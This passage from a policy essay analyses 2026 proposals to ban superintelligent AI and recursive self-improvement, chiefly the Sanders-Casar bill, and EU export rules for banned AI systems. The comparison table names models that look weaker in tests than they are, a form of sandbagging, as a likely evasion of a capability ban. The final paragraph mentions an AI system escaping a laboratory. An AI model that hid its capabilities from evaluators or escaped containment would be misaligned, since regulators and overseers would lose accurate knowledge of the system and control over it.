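Members of the US Congress proposed several bans on this kind of research in autumn 2026. The broadest is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September as a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a temporary pause in advanced AI development (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They introduced it on 23 September, and it has not become law. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept.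 of AI* (2026) reports that it would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar issued before introducing their bill, defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity".

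The pause would last until the new department had rules and a procedure for reviewing models. The department would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

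The bill's text goes further than the summary's definition. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, reports that the bill also prohibits systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, internally or externally. Criminal penalties would apply to both reckless and intentional violations.

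This is a limit on a capability. A laboratory would break it by keeping a model that could automate research, even if the laboratory used the model only for translation. A ban on using models to automate research would let the same laboratory keep the model and sell it for any other purpose. The table compares the two approaches.

| | Ban on automating AI research | Ban on systems able to automate it |
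|---|---|---|
| What breaks the rule | Letting AI do the research | Building or keeping a system that could do it |
| Evidence an inspector needs | Records of who or what did the work | Tests of what the system can do |
| Lawful activity lost | Faster AI research | Every use of the banned models, including medicine and ordinary programming |
| Likely way around it | People who approve the AI's decisions without checking them | Models that appear weaker in tests than they are |
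| If someone steals a model | The thief can use it for the forbidden research | There is no such model to steal, if everyone has obeyed |

The capability limit addresses all three criticisms of application bans. It removes the ability itself, leaves investors no permitted use to turn to and applies before deployment. But it also prohibits far more. Reason argues that the bill would outlaw models already in use, because its sponsors have said that current models can automate research to build smarter AI. The argument is persuasive as a reading of the bill's wording. Supporters could answer that the pause is meant to halt such models, but the ban would then cover models well short of superintelligence.

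The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) objects that a ban on AI advances would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families. This is a serious objection to a capability limit, because the banned models could provide all of these benefits. It is weaker against a ban on automated AI research alone, which would delay better models but leave doctors free to use the current ones.

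Some opponents of the ban support other AI regulation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, favours a new AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, may be needed. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral.

Casar has since suggested starting with a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on 11 November, he called it a priority for the next Congress and thought it might attract some Republicans. Representative Ro Khanna had announced a broader package in late September that included a temporary ban on recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against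 developing superintelligence the same month, though such bills seldom become law without the government's support.

A narrower bill banning only recursive self-improvement would still need to define it. When asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the broader bill, which uses the term once and does not define it. If drafters copied that bill's precursor clause, the narrower bill would outlaw many of the same models. If they instead prohibited the activity, by requiring that people make certain research decisions, companies could keep their current products, but inspectors would need access to internal records.

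### Bans and borders

Companies in the EU can generally export AI systems they may not sell at home. The AI Act's prohibitions apply to supply and use within the EU, and the Act does not separately ban exports. A French company could therefore sell emotion recognition software to a call centre in Brazil to monitor its staff. The Act could still apply if the results were used in the EU, for example by a European parent company.

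This trade predates the Act. Amnesty International reported in *Out of Control* (2020) that companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands had sold surveillance technology to Chinese customers, including face recognition for the police in Shanghai. Campaigners asked EU legislators to forbid the export of systems banned at home, but they did not succeed. If a practice violates human dignity by its nature, as the Commission's reasoning implies, it is hard to explain why European companies may profit from it abroad.

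Another EU law, the 2021 regulation on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), fills part of the gap. It can require a licence to export tools designed for covert surveillance if they may contribute to repression or serious human rights violations. Under the Commission's guidance, these tools sometimes include face and emotion recognition. The regulation probably would not cover a system that openly scores office workers.

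The UK's nudification offence covers making a tool, so selling only to foreigners is no defence. A ban on an application that could cause a catastrophe would also need to cover making it, because a biological design tool or an autonomous weapon can endanger the country that exported it.

There is little public evidence that leading AI developers have moved to another country because of an application ban. Companies more often withhold a product. Clearview AI left the Canadian market in 2020 during an investigation by privacy regulators, and Ash blocked its users in Illinois. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-capable models from the EU, and Apple delayed several AI features there. But Meta and Apple were objecting to uncertainty over data protection and competition law, so their decisions are weak evidence of how companies respond to bans.

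A frontier laboratory is harder to move than a website because it depends on specialised staff, enormous amounts of electricity and chips whose export the United States controls. But a company can rent computing power abroad, and researchers can change employers. The sponsors of the US superintelligence bill accept that a national ban would not be enough. Their bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against the development of superintelligence anywhere.

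Keeping a product out of one jurisdiction also protects people there much less when the danger is catastrophic. A chatbot that is unavailable in Illinois cannot give bad advice to someone there. But a pandemic that began with a design tool in another country would still reach Illinois, and an AI system that escaped from a laboratory abroad could too.
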